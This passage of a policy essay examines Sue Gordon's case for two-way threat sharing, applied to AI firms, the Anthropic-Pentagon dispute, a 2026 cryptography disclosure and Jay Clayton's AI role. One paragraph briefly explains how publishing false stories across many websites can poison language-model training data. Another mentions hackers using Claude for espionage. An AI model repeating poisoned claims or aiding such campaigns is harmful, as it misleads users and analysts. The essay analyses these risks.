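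Gordon still listed fear of over-regulation as a barrier nine years after the Act passed. One likely reason is that the Act covers the information a company shares, but a regulator that learns of a breach another way can still question the company. The Act's protections also do not address the other barrier, because they give an agency no reason to reveal what it knows about an adversary's intent.

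Its supporters point to the volume of sharing. CSIS's *Why Congress Must Protect Cyber Sharing* says the government's Automated Indicator Sharing platform has helped over 200 participants outside the federal government exchange millions of unclassified indicators a year. Some of those participants are industry groups that can pass indicators on to their members, so the platform may reach many more companies than that. But Gordon considers technical traces like these insufficient, and the number shared is weak evidence of how many attacks they stopped.

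CSIS also credits the Act with contributing to rapid responses to SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon. "Rapid" is generous, because both campaigns went undetected for a long time. Sharing probably helped other victims search their networks once someone had found the intruders, which is what indicators are most useful for.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), voluntary sharing is limited because most sharing groups serve a single industry and hear only from companies that choose to take part. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a forum for companies and the government, has the same problem. Carnegie calls it "a coalition of the willing" that gives an incomplete picture. If the government hears about an attack late, it also has less time to warn others.

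The Act lapsed in September 2025, and companies have since depended on temporary extensions. While it was out of force, AEI, a Washington think tank that wanted it restored, reported an estimated 80 percent fall in the sharing of threat intelligence. AEI gave the example of a bank that notices unusual activity on its network, possibly the start of a wider attack on the financial industry, and risks legal trouble if it tells anyone. A fall close to that size would strongly support Gordon's view that companies hold back out of fear, and would suggest that lawsuits worry them at least as much as regulators do. However, the estimate comes from an advocate, and it measures how much companies shared, not how useful the information was. Temporary extensions are a poor substitute for a settled law because a company's lawyers must consider what happens if the protection expires again.

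Daniel, who runs an organisation where security companies exchange threat information, told the House committee that sharing information only matters if someone acts on it. He wanted law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies to time their actions to reinforce one another. Krebs cited a recent police operation against the Emotet malware network and Microsoft's action against the Trickbot network as examples of what government and companies could each do. By 2024 Gordon was praising the FBI and companies for working closely together to find threats early and take them down.

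Such work needs staff as well as legal protection. Krebs said that when he ran CISA, about $1.2 billion of its $2.2 billion budget went to cyber security, and two programmes took some $800 million of that. He said his biggest regret was that, after paying for incident response, the agency had very little left for working with the companies and utilities that run critical infrastructure.

### Privacy and access to private servers

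Sharing can also expose people who have nothing to do with an attack. A malicious email is a useful indicator, but it may contain its recipient's name and private correspondence. The 2015 Act exempts shared information from public records requests, so customers cannot use one to find out what a company has shared about them. The exemption also encourages companies to share, and Congress cannot easily remove it without reviving their fears about sharing.

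Gordon and Rosenbach had praised a recent rule change that let the government go further, by entering private servers it knew foreign governments had infected and removing the malware. When NPR's Adrian Florido asked her about this power, Gordon said that speed was essential and that it was "relatively easy" to write a legal framework that also protected privacy, which she called important to free and open societies. She thought the FBI had used the power entirely within the law.

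Her answer deals with whether the FBI acted legally, but a company may have other worries. Agents who enter a server to remove malware could see customer records or damage a working system, and the owner would have to explain what happened to its customers. Clear limits on what agents may look at and keep would make this power easier to accept, especially for the companies Gordon hopes will volunteer what they know.

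## Applying the argument to AI companies

While in office, Gordon was excited by private companies' work in artificial intelligence (AI), but she did not think intelligence agencies could simply buy the technology and use it. She told The Cipher Brief that companies were "not assuring the algorithms in the same way that we would need". Assuring an algorithm means showing, through tests and records of how its makers built it, that people can rely on it for a particular job. She also said companies mostly made "relatively simple kinds of A.I." for single domains, such as recognising objects in pictures. She wanted software that could find patterns across domains. Such software might connect a satellite image with an intercepted call and a shipping record.

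The complaint about single domains no longer applies. General-purpose models work with text, images and computer code, and the agencies are in a hurry to use them. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, says a risk-free approach does not exist and the agency has "to move fast". The NSA wants AI to help its analysts search huge collections of data, and its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The armed forces have gone further. DefenseScoop cites Wall Street Journal reports that they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They had access to it through a contract with Palantir, which Gordon lists among In-Q-Tel's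 successes.

In September 2019, a month after leaving office, Gordon told the Kalaris Intelligence Conference that the government was behind companies in most fields of AI and was unlikely to catch up soon. According to Nextgov's *Spy Agencies Must Work Through AI’s Ethical Issues, Former Leader Says*, she wanted agencies to become "fast followers" that adopt new tools as they reach the market. She also wanted them to use information collected by outside organisations, including ones they did not yet know how to trust. "We cannot have the world knowing more than we know," she said.

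Agencies would also have to earn the public's trust, because AI would let them learn far more from people's data. Gordon asked officials to consider privacy and civil liberties at every stage of building AI systems. Nextgov reports that she thought the government was better placed than the private sector to handle the ethics of AI.

Following fast makes it harder to meet the standard of assurance Gordon had asked for earlier, because an agency that adopts a tool as soon as it goes on sale has less time to test it. An agency could start with work where mistakes do little harm, such as sorting documents, and test the tool further before using it for anything else.

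### Controls, restraint and "one is none"

Gordon spoke to the United States Studies Centre around May 2023, just after a large security conference in San Francisco and about six months after ChatGPT's release. She said 2022 was "the last time we talked about AI in the future". Companies were deploying language models at a speed she found "mind blowing", and hardly anyone was first asking how people might misuse them.

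"I do think we need some controls," Gordon said, and she thought the government should set them. She liked what Europe and Australia were doing but doubted that their rules would transfer easily to the United States, where free speech and freedom of action are central to the culture. She thought rules about content were the hardest to write. In her view, Facebook and Twitter meant well when the government left that job to them, but they quickly started down a slippery slope. She was more hopeful about rules on data and privacy, which she said the country needed anyway.

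She also asked companies to recognise that "not everything they can do should they do". She admitted this would be hard. The American constitution limits the government and not the people, so companies tend to go as far as the law lets them. A company that holds back may also lose customers to one that does not.

Her interviewer, Miah Hammond-Errey, asked about Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine's army had come to depend on it after the Russian invasion, which gave Musk influence over the war. Gordon's first answer was to have more than one supplier, because a government should not be "beholden to someone who could decide that they didn't want to continue". She quoted the saying "one is none". Her second was to make companies understand that they are national security decision-makers, as she had long argued.

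Having several suppliers helps only if the customer can switch between them in time. A second satellite network is little use to soldiers who have no terminals for it. Switching AI models is hard because a new model needs approval to run on classified networks, and staff have built their work around how the old one behaves. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text.

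Gordon's second answer leaves a harder problem, because a company could take its security role seriously and still conclude that the government is wrong. She seems to expect companies that understand this role to make choices the government can accept.

### Gordon's podcast on AI

Gordon and Eric Koepp, a former Marine and entrepreneur, often discuss AI companies on their weekly podcast, *Understandable Insights*, which began in July 2025. The show notes summarise the two hosts' discussion, so they are a less precise guide to Gordon's views than her interviews and testimony.

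According to the notes for *Power Without Permission*, a February 2026 episode of Understandable Insights, technology companies act as "economic engines, civic spaces, and geopolitical actors" without the obligations that usually come with that much power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described AI as in its "technological adolescence", and the notes credit Gordon with calling it powerful but not yet wise. In 2023 she had asked companies to restrain themselves, and the talk of obligations suggests she had come to expect less from voluntary restraint.

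The same episode covered Russia's poisoning of AI training data. Language models are trained on text, much of it from the internet. Someone who publishes the same false story on hundreds of websites may get it into that text, and the model may then repeat it to people who have never visited the sites. In 2023 Gordon thought intelligence agencies were well protected against fakes, because a forger can rarely make the time, place and technical details all agree. That protection is weaker if the analysts' software was trained on the forgeries.

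Gordon's case for two-way sharing fits this problem well. An agency may know which websites Russia runs, and an AI company knows which websites it trained on. The company needs only a list of addresses, which the agency can often release without exposing a spy.

AI companies can also warn others. In November 2025 Gordon and Koepp discussed Anthropic's report that hackers had used Claude to run much of a spying campaign. Anthropic could see the attack because the hackers were using its product. According to the notes in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Understandable Insights*, "the real risk" is the combination of intent and AI's scale. The companies are targets too. An April 2026 episode covered a White House memo on the industrial-scale theft of American AI.

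In May 2026 the podcast turned to how citizens should think about such stories. Understandable Insights' *Better Questions* proposes asking what problem a project solves, what has to be true for it to work, what incentives drive the people involved and what further effects it will have. The hosts applied these questions to robotaxis, then suggested questions about AI for voters to ask their representatives.

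The NSA's plan for its analysts shows how the method might work. The problem is that people cannot read everything the agency collects. The plan assumes that the software will not leave out the one message that matters. The supplier wants the agency to use its product as much as possible, and managers want to show that they have saved time. If the plan succeeds, the agency may have fewer analysts who can do the work without the software. The next episode, on cyber security, was about this kind of dependence, and its notes in Understandable Insights' *Better Questions* (2026) list cloud computing, hospitals and payments among the systems modern life relies on.

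### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of its models in classified operations. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to agree, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to force it to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons "cannot be relied upon to exercise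 the critical judgment" of trained troops, Security Management reported.

The Pentagon argued that elected governments and their laws, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces operate. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, told DefenseScoop that the department wanted guardrails and would obey existing laws on surveillance, but would not let a company set the rules. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted to develop fully autonomous weapons. If that was true, the two sides differed little in immediate practice and were mostly arguing about who should make the final decision.

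Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon formally notified it of the designation on 4 March. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls the designation unprecedented for an American company. It cut Anthropic off from defence work under a rule meant to stop foreign adversaries from harming national security systems. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude at once but gave the Pentagon six months, because the model was deeply embedded in classified systems, including some used in the Iran war. SecurityWeek reported in March that Anthropic said it would sue.

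The designation could also hurt Anthropic's other business. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, speaking on Lawfare before the formal notice, compared it to a sanctions regime. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and are also defence contractors. On the broadest reading of Hegseth's order, they would have to stop supplying it, which Rozenshtein said would be "effectively a death sentence" for the company.

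Gordon and Koepp discussed the dispute in three consecutive episodes from Understandable Insights. The notes for *The Framework Without The Foundation*, released on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, describe it as a case of leaders putting off the hard work of governance. They include the line "You can't substitute money or speed or rhetoric for legitimacy," but don't name the speaker. The dispute came up again in *Independence Is Not Insulation* (2026), and a week later the hosts discussed the designation itself in *When the Rules Stop Working*. In the notes for that episode, Gordon argues that the deeper issue is that many existing rules no longer suit today's conditions. None of the notes records her taking a side.

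Both sides could find support in her earlier statements. The Pentagon could point out that she thought the government was better placed than companies to handle the ethics of AI, and that she warned against depending on a supplier who might withdraw. Michael expressed the same worry when he said he needed a supplier "who's not going to wig out in the middle". Anthropic could answer that she had asked companies to recognise that they should not do some of the things they can do. A promise to obey the law is also less reassuring if, as she argues, the rules no longer work.

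Gordon's advice on suppliers fits the facts better than either side's position. The Pentagon had let itself depend on a model that it needed months to replace, and "one is none" described that danger well. It could have dealt with the danger by buying from other companies, as it began to do when it signed a contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Labelling Anthropic a risk to other contractors went well beyond declining to buy from it, and threatened to leave the country with one fewer supplier.

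Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, made a similar point. According to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026), he said "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI," and warned that the designation could undo decades of work to build trust with Silicon Valley. His criticism is more credible because he sits on the board of OpenAI, which stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. In CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), the NSA's first chief risk officer compares the dispute with the rift that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures.

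The dispute also weakens Gordon's old defence of In-Q-Tel, that the CIA would still control how it used a technology. That was true of a database, but the maker of an AI model can restrict its use by contract and train it to refuse certain requests, so the customer no longer has sole control over its use.

### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, nine months after the designation, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had warned the US government before telling the public.

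They did not name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

The government had already begun to pass the warning on. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that on 2 December the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The United States also briefed Britain's cyber security agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

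In October 2025, Gordon and Koepp had discussed a related danger called "harvest-now, decrypt-later", in which a spy agency records encrypted messages and keeps them until it can read them. A company that waits for a working attack before changing its encryption may therefore already have lost its secrets.

Gordon made her argument before the disclosure, so applying it to this case is an inference. The case strongly supports her view that companies may know things the government does not. It also suggests a way to give a useful warning without exposing its source. The companies kept their methods secret but told everyone to move to the new standards. They could do this because a safe replacement already existed and was the same for everybody. A warning that a foreign government plans to attack a particular port could not come with a ready-made fix that works for everyone.

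But withholding the details had a drawback, because a bank with thousands of systems could not tell from the statement which algorithms to replace first. The details may not stay secret either, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too.

Another difficulty with telling the government first is that a company cannot easily control what the government does with the discovery. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, and a weakness in widely used cryptography is valuable for both jobs. The agency's call to speed up the switch away from vulnerable cryptography shows it defending the most sensitive American networks, but it might still read the messages of foreigners who switch more slowly.

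### A partner that also makes policy

In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took on the White House's AI portfolio. He now leads discussions on domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An admirer quoted in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) calls him "hyper-competent". Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Gordon has held up as a model for cyber security, so he knows how to write rules for companies.

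There is a good case for combining the jobs. A director who knows what foreign spies are trying to steal from AI companies can make sure policy takes it into account. A company with an urgent discovery can also call one senior official, who can alert the agencies and start changing the rules the same day.

However, the arrangement makes it riskier for companies to confide in Clayton. They already fear regulation, as Gordon has said, and a company that told him about a dangerous ability in its newest model would be informing the person who steers AI policy. The 2015 Act may not protect the company, because a model's dangerous abilities may not count as cyber threat information.

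Clayton's analysts face a different pressure. If he favours a policy because he believes Chinese AI is far behind, an assessment that it is catching up will embarrass him. The podcast's notes on a March 2026 episode about the agencies' annual threat assessment include the warning that "When intelligence and policy blur, both suffer." This applies directly to Clayton's AI job, although Gordon and Koepp recorded the episode long before he took it.

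That same month they discussed a proposal to move In-Q-Tel under the director's office. If it went ahead, the official who steers AI policy would also oversee a fund that invests in technology companies. A company turned down by the fund might wonder whether its views on regulation had counted against it.

Clayton could reduce these risks by having one team receive companies' warnings and a different team write policy, with a written rule on what the two may share. The rule would have to let warnings about urgent threats through, since Anthropic and OpenAI presumably wanted the government to act on what they told it. It could still bar officials from using a company's own report to penalise that company.
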